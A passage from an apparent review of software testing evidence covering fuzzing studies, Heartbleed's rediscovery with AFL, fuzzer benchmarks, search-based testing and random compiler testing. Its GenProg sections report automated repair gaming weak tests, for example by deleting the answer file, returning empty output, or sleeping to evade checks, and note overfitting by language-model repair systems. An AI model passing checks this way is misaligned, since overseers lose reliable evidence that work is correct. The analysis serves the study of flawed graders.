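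Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, objects to a related method, in which a biologist catches two samples of fish from a lake and uses the overlap to estimate how many fish there are. He argues that this fails for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashing inputs reveal the same vulnerability, and because the two samples are not statistically independent. Counting paths instead of vulnerabilities mostly removes the first difficulty, because a fuzzer can tell paths apart automatically. But there is no known way to turn a number of unseen paths into a number of vulnerabilities, so Spring's scepticism about estimating vulnerabilities seems right. He also argues, from the proof that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice.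 This is less convincing, because the lack of a general method for listing a program's flaws doesn't show that any particular program has many.

### Anderson's lone attacker

A defender can usually do far more testing than an attacker. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that the extra testing may not help much. He imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who defends the computer, can do 10 million.

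According to Anderson, after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but the chance that Brian's include Paddy's is only 10%. Two of these figures don't follow from his assumptions:

- A million bugs at one per billion hours each make one discovery per 1,000 hours of testing. Paddy can therefore expect one bug in his first year, as Anderson says.
- Brian can expect 10,000,000/1,000 = 10,000 bugs, or slightly fewer because of repeats. Anderson has ten times as many.
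- The chance that Brian has found Paddy's particular bug is 10,000,000/1,000,000,000 = 1%, where Anderson has 10%.

The corrected figures make Anderson's argument stronger. He expects Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years, but the chance of that is only about 10%, and Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance. If Brian fixes all 10,000 bugs after the first year, he removes only 1% of the total, so Paddy needs about 1,010 hours instead of 1,000 to find one of the rest.

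Paddy, the attacker, can use any bug, while Brian, the defender, has to find the same one Paddy found. If there are B bugs, each with probability p of being found per try, Paddy needs about 1/(Bp) tries and Brian needs about 1/p, which is B times as many. Anderson concedes that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 helpers, but Brian is no more likely to have found any particular bug. Anderson also mentions ways the defender could overcome this disadvantage, such as using a new compiler that removes a whole class of bugs at once, or making the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs.

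The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that every bug is equally rare, which is one of the cases where Böhme and Falk's law fails. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson calls a similar example extreme and also describes a model in which bugs differ in rarity and the failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is about K/t. In support, he cites a 1985 study of IBM mainframes that found software needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it runs for 100,000 hours between failures. The K/t model is Böhme and Falk's law in another form, because if the number of flaws found grows as K ln t, new ones turn up at a rate of K/t.

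Under that model Paddy does much worse, because Brian has already spent 10 million hours removing the bugs that are easiest to find. If K is 4.3, as in the example of ten flaws per factor of ten, Paddy needs about 2.3 million hours to find a bug, and his chance of finding one in a year is about 0.04%. K would have to be 10,000, or about 23,000 flaws per factor of ten, for him to expect one bug a year. So a lone attacker who searches the same way as the defender has good odds only if the software contains a very large number of rare flaws.

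Both versions assume that Paddy and Brian draw their tests the same way. Anderson notes that testers differ in skills and preferences, and that after one person has tested software until it seems very reliable, a second person often soon finds several bugs.

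## Laboratory trials with random inputs and known bugs

The calculations above depend on how likely a random input is to trigger a flaw, which testers can learn only by trying. Barton Miller's group at Wisconsin has published five studies since 1990 that test programs with random inputs. According to the project's web page, UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the studies all use an unguided search and no model of the program. They count a program as failing only if it crashes or hangs, so one that prints nonsense passes.

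### Thirty years of random characters

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) got the idea for *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* during a thunderstorm, when one of them was connected to his office computer by telephone. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and some of them crashed ordinary programs. The researchers then wrote a generator of random characters and fed its output, up to 100,000 characters at a time, to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs. Later studies extended the method to other systems and to programs with graphical interfaces.

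| Study | Programs | Tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command-line, six Unix systems | 49–85 per system | 24–33% |
| 1995 | Command-line, seven commercial Unix systems | 60–80 per system | 15–43% |
| 1995 | Command-line, Linux | 55 | 9% |
| 1995 | Command-line, GNU | 47 | 6% |
| 2000 | Graphical, Windows NT | 33 | 45% |
| 2006 | Command-line, Mac OS X | 135 | 7% |
| 2006 | Graphical, Mac OS X | 30 | 73% |
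| 2020 | Command-line, Linux | 74 | 12% |
| 2020 | Command-line, macOS | 76 | 16% |
| 2020 | Command-line, FreeBSD | 78 | 19% |

In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues retested three of the earlier systems. Their failure rates had fallen from 29% to 23%, from 33% to 18% and from 24% to 20%. But many of the bugs from 1990 were still there, although the group had made its tools and bug reports public. The researchers also sent random data to network services and couldn't crash any of them. The services may have been sound, or they may only have rejected random data early.

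Random characters are a poor test of a graphical program, so Forrester and Miller (2000), in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications*, sent each program 25,000 random key presses and mouse actions that a user could have produced. Fifteen of the 33 programs failed, including two versions of Microsoft Word. Two further tests bypassed the keyboard and mouse and sent 500,000 internal Windows messages with random contents, and 82% and 97% of the programs failed. Some of these messages contain memory addresses, which the programs apparently used without checking, so the higher figures may mostly reflect one common mistake. Miller, Cooksey and Moore (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, found the worst results among graphical programs, where 22 of 30 failed on valid input.

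Fuzzing was standard practice by 2020, and Miller, Zhang and Heymann had hoped that the flaws their original method finds would have become rare. Instead, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021) reports higher failure rates than in their earlier tests of Linux and Mac OS X. But the new tests used larger inputs, up to about 100 megabytes instead of 100 kilobytes. On Linux, three of the nine failing programs failed only on inputs above the old maximum. Excluding them lowers the rate to 8%, slightly below the 9% of 1995. The same correction leaves macOS at about 11%, compared with 7% in 2006, but the 2006 list of programs was nearly twice as long. The results are therefore weak evidence that these utilities got worse, but better evidence that thirty years of progress in testing had not removed such flaws.

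Many of the bugs were simple. The parser generator bison hung on a file containing a single carriage return. In ctags, which indexes source code, one loop copied text into a fixed block of memory without checking its size, although another loop a few lines later did check. The faulty loop dated from 1994. Other bugs were recent, including one from 2019 in the file-transfer program ftp. Some of the hangs were just slow runs. The testers gave each program five minutes, and the calculator dc would have finished in six hours. Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. None crashed, but three hung or ran so long that the researchers counted them as hung.

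Outsiders can easily repeat the experiment. *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, describes using the original tools to find bugs in a modern version of Ubuntu Linux.

The flaws in these studies must have been easy to trigger, because each program received so few inputs. In 2006, each command-line program received 24 files of random characters. If we treat the files as independent tries, a flaw that one file in ten triggers has a 92% chance of appearing at least once, while a flaw that one file in a thousand triggers has about a 2% chance. The series therefore strongly supports the prevalence claim for ordinary utilities, because even flaws this easy to trigger survived for decades in software that millions of people used. It supports the search claim only for easy flaws. The series also counts failing programs rather than bugs, so a program with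 one bug counts the same as a program with fifty. Most of the failures may have been useless to an attacker.

### Finding Heartbleed again

Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before anyone reported it in April 2014. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Boeck, 2015) tested whether fuzzing would have found it sooner. Boeck ran the fuzzer AFL on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL, and it found the bug in about six hours on his machine.

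AFL could fuzz only file input, but the flaw was in code that handles network connections. Hanno Boeck, a security journalist, therefore wrote a harness in which two copies of OpenSSL talk to each other inside one program. It saves each message of their opening exchange to a file and can replace any message with the contents of another file. He gave AFL the first message as its only seed and compiled everything with AddressSanitizer. He also chose a short, insecure encryption key to speed up each run, raised AFL's time limit and switched off its memory limit. The resulting crash was a read of 32,768 bytes in the function that handles "heartbeat" messages, which the bug is named after.

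Boeck tried not to use what he knew about the bug, and nothing in the harness refers to heartbeats. But he knew that this version of OpenSSL had a serious flaw in its connection code, and that the flaw was a read overflow, which is the kind of error AddressSanitizer catches. Someone without this knowledge might have stopped after an hour, or spent a month on a different part of the library, such as the certificate parser, which was much easier to fuzz because it already accepted files.

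Zalewski, who wrote AFL, was cautious about the result. *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* (Wheeler, 2015) quotes a message in which he said that he tried to be sceptical of such claims for other projects and that it was only fair to treat his own the same way. He also asked on the same mailing list why nobody had found the bug with AFL earlier, and whether it had been too hard to set up. Arnold (2015) replied that saving network messages as files was clever but would not scale far beyond the opening exchanges of a few protocols. Boeck adds that AFL was barely known when Heartbleed became public, and that he had failed to make an early version work with AddressSanitizer. He doubts that AFL could have found the bug easily then.

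Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently. Boeck reports that Codenomicon found it with a fuzzer built specifically for the protocol, so people had supplied knowledge of the message format, which AFL did without. Kostya Serebryany told Boeck that LLVM's fuzzer, which he worked on, found the bug even faster than AFL. The AFL experiment is good evidence that blind search can find a subtle and important flaw within hours, once a person has connected it to the right code and given it a suitable oracle.

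### Why one run proves little

Most published trials compare a new fuzzer with older ones. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Their own extensive trials showed that these problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions.

Comparisons between fuzzers need care partly because chance affects how quickly each one finds a bug. Suppose two identical copies of an unguided fuzzer look for the same rare bug. If one copy ran at half speed, it would still find the bug first one time in three. At equal speed, each copy therefore has a one in three chance of finding the bug in less than half the other's time. In two thirds of trials, one copy will look at least twice as fast as the other, although they are the same program. Repeated runs and a statistical test are needed to distinguish a real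 improvement from luck.

The choice of measure can also change which fuzzer wins. One fuzzer may find eight bugs in the first hour and then stop, while another finds ten but needs a week. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), which proposes a framework for fair comparisons, points out that a count of bugs suits services that fuzz the same software for months, while the time to each bug matters more to a developer with a release date. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) reviews 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and reports that many ignored existing guidelines for evaluating fuzzers. It also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm their claims.

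### Planted bugs and restored bugs

Researchers can measure what share of a program's bugs a fuzzer finds only if they already know what the bugs are. One way to get such programs is to plant bugs automatically, as the LAVA system does. Its best-known test set, LAVA-M, has an average of 566 bugs per program, but according to *The Impact of Magma* (2026) they are all of one artificial type. A fuzzer with a special technique for finding that type can score very well on LAVA-M without being any better on ordinary software.

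The makers of *Magma* (2020) instead restored 118 real bugs to current versions of seven programs, an average of about 17 each. They started from bug reports, worked out which code changes had fixed each bug, and undid those changes in the latest version. This takes some care, because developers often fix several things at once. For each bug they also wrote a condition that becomes true exactly when the fault occurs. With these conditions, Magma separates three events:

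- The fuzzer reaches a bug when the faulty line executes.
- It triggers the bug when the fault condition is met.
- It detects the bug when it recognizes that something has gone wrong.

In GitHub's web server example, the fuzzer reached the faulty division many times but never triggered the bug because it lacked the right inputs. Without a sanitizer, a fuzzer that sends OpenSSL a Heartbleed message triggers the bug but usually doesn't detect it, so it needs a better oracle. Magma can also stop the program whenever a fault condition is met, which imitates a perfect sanitizer and removes the detection problem from the comparison.

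Restoring bugs is laborious, and many comparisons instead use coverage, which a fuzzer can measure on any program. FuzzBench, Google's free service for comparing fuzzers, mainly reports coverage. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman found that coverage correlates strongly with the number of bugs found, but that the fuzzer with the most coverage does not necessarily find the most bugs.

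These findings are compatible. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never executes, so a campaign that covers much more code will usually find more bugs. But good fuzzers often cover nearly the same amount. If one covers 10,000 jumps and another 10,300, the difference may matter less than which values each tries once it reaches the risky code. Coverage is therefore more useful for noticing that a fuzzer is stuck than for choosing between two that aren't.

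### From known bugs to unknown ones

A trial on known bugs can show that blind search finds a particular flaw, and how long it takes with a given harness, seed and oracle. A failed trial is harder to interpret. Google's researchers spent 150 CPU-hours fuzzing the SQLite database without finding a bug they already knew about. They might have found it with more time or a different harness, but adding time alone can be expensive because finding each additional flaw tends to take exponentially more machines.

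Random testing cannot find some known bugs in any practical amount of time. Boeck, writing for the Fuzzing Project, describes an error in OpenSSL's code for squaring large numbers that gave a wrong result for only one input in 2¹²⁸. At a billion random inputs a second, the first hit would take about 10²² years on average. The error also doesn't cause a crash, so detecting it would take differential testing.

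A high score on known bugs is a poor guide to how many others remain. Suppose a fuzzer finds 60 of Magma's 118 restored bugs, along with 30 that nobody knew about. If it finds unknown bugs at the same rate as restored ones, about half, the programs had roughly 59 unknown bugs and 29 are left. Biologists estimate fish populations from marked fish in the same way, and both estimates are too low if the known group is easier to find than the rest. Somebody had already found every restored bug, perhaps with a fuzzer, while the unknown ones had escaped all earlier searches and are probably harder to find. If so, more than 29 are left, and the trial can't show how many more.

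Boeck also ran his harness on the latest version of OpenSSL, where he had no known bug to look for. It found nothing, but he didn't conclude that the code was free of bugs. He suggested trying other protocol versions and extensions.

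## Evolutionary search for tests and for patches

AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and discards the rest, however close they came. Search-based software testing instead gives every test a numerical score, called its fitness, and searches for tests that score higher, often with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random tests, picks mostly the best-scoring ones as parents, combines and randomly alters them to make new tests, and repeats.

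### Scoring a near miss

Suppose a tester wants to reach the last line of this code:

```
if length >= 100:
    if x == 4312:
        crash()
```

*Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) defines the two parts of the usual fitness function. The approach level counts the decisions the test did not reach on the way to the target. The branch distance measures how far the values were from satisfying the condition where the test turned away from the target. For "length ≥ 100" with a length of 42, *Search-Based Fuzzing For RESTful APIs That Use MongoDB* (2025) gives the branch distance as 100 − 42 + K, where K is a positive constant. For an equality, the branch distance is the absolute difference between the two sides.

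The full score, according to *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020), is the approach level plus a normalized branch distance. A common way to normalize a distance d is d/(d + 1), which is always below 1, so passing a decision counts for more than getting closer to passing it. With K = 1, and with lower scores being better, the example gives:

| length | x | Approach level | Branch distance | Score |
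|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 9,000 | 1 | 59 | 1.983 |
| 150 | 9,000 | 0 | 4,688 | 0.9998 |
| 150 | 4,000 | 0 | 312 | 0.997 |
| 150 | 4,311 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 4,312 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the length is large enough, even a very simple search finds x. One such search starts with x at 0, doubles its step after every improvement, and returns to a step of 1 after every failure, changing direction if necessary. It climbs to 4,095, overshoots, starts again with small steps and reaches 4,312 on its 34th run. Randomly guessing a 32-bit value would take 4.3 billion runs on average.

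GitHub's web server bug, the division by 4,312 minus the padding, involves the same number, but the code has no such check. A tester would first have to add the condition "if 4,312 − padding equals 0". The search is blind in either case because its score is only arithmetic on a condition.

### The flag problem

The search loses this guidance if the program reduces the comparison to true or false before the branch that depends on it. Suppose the code stores whether x equals 4312 in a variable called match and later checks "if match". An x of 4311 and an x of 7 then get the same score, so the search has to guess at random. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) calls this the flag problem and gives the example of Java's text comparison x.equals("Hello"), which returns only true or false.

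The remedy, called a testability transformation, is to rewrite the code under test so that the condition yields a distance, such as the number of characters in x that differ from "Hello". The tutorial *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021) similarly advises that a fitness function should not return a yes or no and should ideally measure the distance to the best possible result. Distance is easy to measure for numbers and short texts, but much harder for a condition such as "this signature is valid", because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

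### EvoSuite and Sapienz

EvoSuite uses a genetic algorithm to write Java unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns. In *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?* (2015), Shamshiri, Just and colleagues ran EvoSuite and two other generators on the 357 real bugs from Java projects collected in Defects4J, and the tools found only about half of them.

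Even that result depended on a good oracle, because the researchers generated the tests on the repaired version of each program and then ran them on the faulty version. The expected answers were therefore correct, and a bug showed up as a difference from them. A developer who has only the faulty version would record its wrong answers as the expected ones. The experiment is a fair model of checking whether a later change breaks working code, but not of looking for bugs already there.

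Some of the same researchers also compared EvoSuite's genetic algorithm with random generation, which did about as well. The flag problem is a likely reason. Many conditions in ordinary Java code call a function that returns true or false, or check whether an object exists. Tests that fail to satisfy such a condition all score the same, so evolution has no advantage over chance in finding one that does.

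Facebook has used search-based testing at a much larger scale. *Deploying Search Based Software Engineering with Sapienz at Facebook* (Alshahwan, Gao and colleagues, 2018) describes Sapienz, a tool that evolves sequences of user actions for mobile apps and runs them on hundreds of emulated phones. It went live in September 2017 and began testing every change accepted into Facebook's Android app, which has millions of lines of code. When the app crashes, Sapienz tries to trace the crash to a recent change and sends the responsible engineer a report with a video. Engineers fixed about 75% or more of the crashes it reported.

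So most of the reports were worth acting on. The figure doesn't measure how many bugs Sapienz missed, or how many a random search would have found. People also contributed to the search, since testers can supply patterns of user behaviour for it to build on. Crashes are also a less reliable oracle here than in a small library. Some occur only because an emulator lacks a feature that real phones have, and others occur intermittently, depending on the timing of a server's replies. Alshahwan and colleagues suggest assuming that every test is unreliable in this way.

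### Evolving a patch

Automated program repair applies the same kind of search to the program instead of its inputs. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the best-known system, GenProg, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). GenProg takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It makes random edits, mostly in code that the failing test executes, by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. The fitness of each edited version is a weighted count of the tests it passes. GenProg combines and alters the better versions until one passes every test or time runs out.

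The tests are evaluation code, and GenProg has no model of the purpose of either the tests or the program. Its record is therefore unusually direct evidence of what happens when blind search optimizes against a flawed grader.

The first large trial appeared successful. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* (2012).

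Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They first checked whether each patched program produced the right outputs for the tests GenProg had used, and then whether the patch was correct.

| | Bugs | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as fixed | 55 | 414 |
| Right output on every test | 18 | 110 |
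| Correct | 2 | 5 |

(They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of function by the developers, so there was nothing to fix.)

The first drop came from two flaws in the grading. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally means success, and did not check the image. GenProg's harness for the programming language PHP counted crashes as passes because it misread the number that the operating system returns when a process ends. The upper bits of that number hold the exit code and the lower bits hold any fatal signal, but the harness discarded the lower bits. The script that ran the tests was also written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a patch could interfere with its own testing. Libtiff and PHP account for all 304 patches that dropped out at this stage.

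The second drop came from tests that were sound but incomplete. Of the 110 remaining patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality or making the program leave it early. Typically only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature satisfied the whole suite. In one libtiff case, the faulty code was a check against integer overflow that rejected valid input. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run their own code.

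Deletions are also easy to find. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete code. Where it succeeded, it had between 737 and 1,699 candidate patches to search, which took from about two minutes to four hours. It found patches that passed all the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with two. In general, it seems that a blind search returns the first passing solution it finds, and that when tests are weak, wrong solutions that pass are far more common than right ones.

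Evolution contributed little to this. In most of the cases, only one test failed at the start, so a version either passed that test or scored no better than the original program. This is the flag problem again, and Qi and colleagues note that a genetic search then easily turns into a random one. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer tries than GenProg.

Better tests ruled out bad patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the grading and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it found none. One reason may be that GenProg could generate very few correct patches. Another system's search space included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches.

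### Patches that fit only the tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem under controlled conditions, using 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from a university course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, so they could build a patch with one set and judge it with the other. A patch that passes the first set but fails part of the second is said to overfit, a term from machine learning.

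The median GenProg patch passed all the tests it was built with and 75% of the other tests. The median for RSRepair, a random search that the paper calls TrpAutoRepair, was also 75%. RSRepair succeeded in 31% of its runs and GenProg in 26%, although GenProg patched slightly more of the programs at least once.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg patched it with the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and its median was the third number, so the patched program passed all six. On the other set of seven tests, the patched program failed two, including one where it returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. The student's original had failed one of the seven.

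The students, who saw only how many tests they had passed, overfitted too. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' patches and the tools'. Understanding what a median is evidently didn't keep the beginners from fitting their patches to the tests. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not carry over to larger software. Tests that covered more of the program reduced overfitting, and tests written by the instructor guided the tools much better than automatically generated ones.

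### The deleted answer file

In the conference talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, described tests that compared a program's output with a file of trusted answers. GenProg's patch made the program delete the file and output nothing. Presumably the comparison found no difference between a missing answer and a missing output.

The talk lists several other such cases:

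- The tests for a sorting program checked that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which is in order.
- A web server had a vulnerability in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. GenProg removed POST requests altogether. It had been given five tests, and with a sixth it produced a good repair.
- To catch infinite loops, some tests measured processor use. GenProg made programs that slept forever, which uses almost none.

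These are one-line items on slides, with no logs or counts of how often each happened. But they are first-hand reports from Weimer, who had no interest in embarrassing the system. He also mentions patches that made PHP always crash because a crash registered as a pass, and Qi and colleagues independently found the faulty line in the harness. The cases are good evidence that blind search can find flaws in evaluation code, including a way to tamper with the answers. However, the flaws were shallow, since a single small edit was often enough to exploit them, and the search could run thousands of candidates with access to the files used to grade them.

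Weimer's practical conclusion was to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test.

### Replies from GenProg's creators

In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues defend GenProg mainly as proof that it was possible to generate useful patches for real programs automatically. They accept that tests only partially describe what a program should do, so an incorrect program can always pass them. But few projects have anything better, and repair systems still rely on tests.

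They also think researchers have become too strict in requiring a patch to match the developer's own. GenProg fixed a flaw in the directory server OpenLDAP with a patch that limited a certain number to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP uses only 30 of these numbers, so the two patches behaved identically in practice. This is a fair point about comparisons in general, but it does little to defend the 2012 results, because Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in every patch they called incorrect.

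Their best argument is that deleting functionality can be the right choice. In one trial GenProg closed a remotely exploitable hole in PHP by disabling the replacement of single characters in a text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 recorded requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it, an operator might well accept such a patch. But ordinary traffic is a weak test of safety. Recorded requests would probably not have revealed the missing overflow check in libtiff either, since only an attacker has a reason to send input that the check would have stopped.

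### Overfitting in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have still not solved patch overfitting. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found on 224 bugs from Defects4J that adding automatically generated tests changed the patches but did not turn incorrect ones into correct ones. A generator can easily supply new inputs, but somebody still has to know the right output. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) also found overfitting in repair tools that derive patches by analysing the program's logic rather than by making random edits. Others have built detectors for overfitted patches, and *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) examines their weaknesses in practice.

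Language models now write many of the patches. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first empirical study of overfitting by systems that try to resolve user-reported problems. These reports rarely include runnable tests, so several systems generate tests from the report, and some revise the code and tests together. A misreading of the report can then affect both, so that incorrect code passes the tests. Because these systems don't search blindly, their failures are evidence only about the tests, not about blind search.

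One safeguard is to have a person approve each patch. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes how the company did this with its repair tool, SapFix. This works only if the reviewer notices what the tests missed. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved developers' chances of fixing a bug, while overfitted ones lowered them by less.

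## Random programs against production compilers

Differential testing needs at least two programs that should agree, and for most software somebody would have to write the second one. Compilers are an exception, because several teams have independently written compilers for the same language.

### Why wrong code is hard to notice

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. If the compiler crashes, the programmer sees an error message, but a miscompilation, in which the compiler produces wrong instructions, goes unnoticed until the compiled program misbehaves. The programmer will then probably look for the mistake in their own code.

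*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from the version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04. A five-line function sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y. GCC compiled it to return 1 (true). A sanitizer would not have caught this bug, because neither the compiler nor the compiled function made a memory error.

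Differential testing supplies the missing oracle. The tester compiles one program with three compilers, runs the three executables and compares their output. If two print 7 and the third prints 9, the third compiler is probably wrong. The method requires a program with only one correct output, which is hard to guarantee in C.

### Csmith

The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it may choose among several options. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Some compilers treat x + 1 > x as always true, yet also compute the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. These answers contradict each other, but neither is a bug. If a random program's output depended on undefined or unspecified behaviour, a disagreement between compilers would not be evidence of a bug.

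Yang and colleagues therefore wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid all of these behaviours or don't depend on them. It builds a program piece by piece:

1. It picks a kind of statement or expression from a grammar of C, using a table of probabilities.
2. It picks the variables, functions and types that the new piece needs, or creates them.
3. It works out which memory each pointer could now refer to and checks that the new piece is safe.
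4. If the check fails, it discards the piece and tries again.

Some hazards depend on values known only when the program runs, so Csmith adds checks to the generated code, such as forcing an array index into its permitted range. A statement in a loop can also be safe on the first pass and unsafe on the second, as when the first line writes through a pointer that the last line sets to null. In such cases, Csmith deletes statements from the end of the loop until the whole program is safe.

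Each program that finishes prints a checksum of its global variables, so testers can compare two compilers by comparing the checksums. About 10% of the programs apparently never finish, and the testers stop those with a time limit.

Yang and colleagues then compare the compilers' results and treat the majority result as correct. They never saw a comparison without a clear majority, a majority that was wrong, or even two unrelated compilers that gave the same wrong result. They suspect this is because most bugs are in the stages that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs a lot between compilers. If every compiler made the same mistake, the comparison would not reveal it.

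Csmith found the most distinct crashes with programs that averaged 81 kilobytes, but no compiler developer would accept a bug report with a program that large, so somebody has to reduce it first. The standard technique, delta debugging, removes parts of the program and keeps each removal after which the failure still occurs. But removing a line that gives a variable its first value can leave a short program with undefined behaviour, whose failure no longer proves a compiler bug. Yang and colleagues had to do part of the reduction by hand. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) presented new reducers because delta debugging often left programs that were too large or invalid.

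Csmith is only partly an example of blind search. Its search is unguided because it doesn't use earlier results, and it has no model of the compiler under test. But its 40,000 lines of code contain a detailed model of what C programs mean, and its developers tuned 80 probabilities by hand and favoured kinds of code that they thought compilers were likely to get wrong.

### The bugs, by compiler

Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers.

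| Compiler | Bugs reported | Crashes | Wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 79 | 50 | 29 |
| LLVM | 202 | 136 | 66 |
| Nine others | more than 44 | no breakdown | no breakdown |

The others included five commercial products. Csmith found both crashes and wrong code in each within a few hours. The team mostly reported a few of each and moved on, so the last row is a poor measure of how many bugs those compilers had. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their highest priority, which blocks a release. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

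The most common cause was a faulty safety check before an optimization. Suppose a program tests whether x equals 0 or is less than −3. If the first number were smaller than the second, the compiler could drop the first test, because any x that passed it would also pass the second. LLVM compared the numbers as unsigned, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293, so it wrongly dropped the first test. The compiled program gave the wrong answer when x was 0.

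In another experiment, the team compiled a million random programs with 21 versions of GCC and LLVM. The newest GCC miscompiled about one program in 18,500, and the newest LLVM about one in 500,000. The LLVM figure rests on about two programs, and developers had already fixed many bugs that Csmith had found. Running a million random programs would very probably reveal flaws this rare. These flaws had remained despite the compilers' own tests and years of use.

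Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's test suite raised the share of lines executed in the compiler's code only from 75.1% to 75.6%, and the gain for LLVM's C compiler was smaller. So Csmith presumably found most of its bugs in code that the existing tests had already run, by giving that code unusual combinations of features.

### Altering code that never runs

A later method, equivalence modulo inputs (EMI), needs only one compiler. The first tool to use it, Orion, appeared in 2014. Suppose a program contains these lines:

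```
if (n > 100)
    total = total * 2;
```

With an input of n = 5, the second line never runs, so deleting it can't change the output for that input. But the compiler must produce code that works for every n, so deleting the line may change which optimizations it applies. Orion runs a program on one input, notes which statements don't execute, and deletes some of them at random to make many variants. If a variant gives a different output on that input, the compiler has miscompiled either the variant or the original.

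Orion can start from existing software as well as from Csmith's programs. Unlike voting, it can also catch a mistake that every compiler makes. Two later tools, Athena and Hermes, extend the idea with more elaborate alterations.

Intel's YARPGen returns to generating programs from scratch. It tracks the types and possible values of variables to avoid undefined behaviour, and it follows policies that make optimizations more likely to apply. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) justify building another generator by noting that Csmith had apparently stopped finding new bugs in the then-current GCC and LLVM, but EMI and other techniques went on to find many. They conclude that a generator stops finding bugs, even when some remain, because its biases keep it from reaching parts of the compiler. A residual risk estimate made when Csmith stopped finding bugs could therefore have been accurate for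 further testing with Csmith but badly wrong for testing with EMI.

*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives totals for these tools and for Orange, a pair of generators that specialize in arithmetic.

| Method | Bugs | Of which miscompilations |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith, to November 2013, all compilers | 481 | about 120 |
| EMI, GCC and LLVM | over 1,600 | about 550 |
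| YARPGen, GCC and LLVM | over 150 | 38 |
| Orange, GCC and LLVM | 60 | about 25 |

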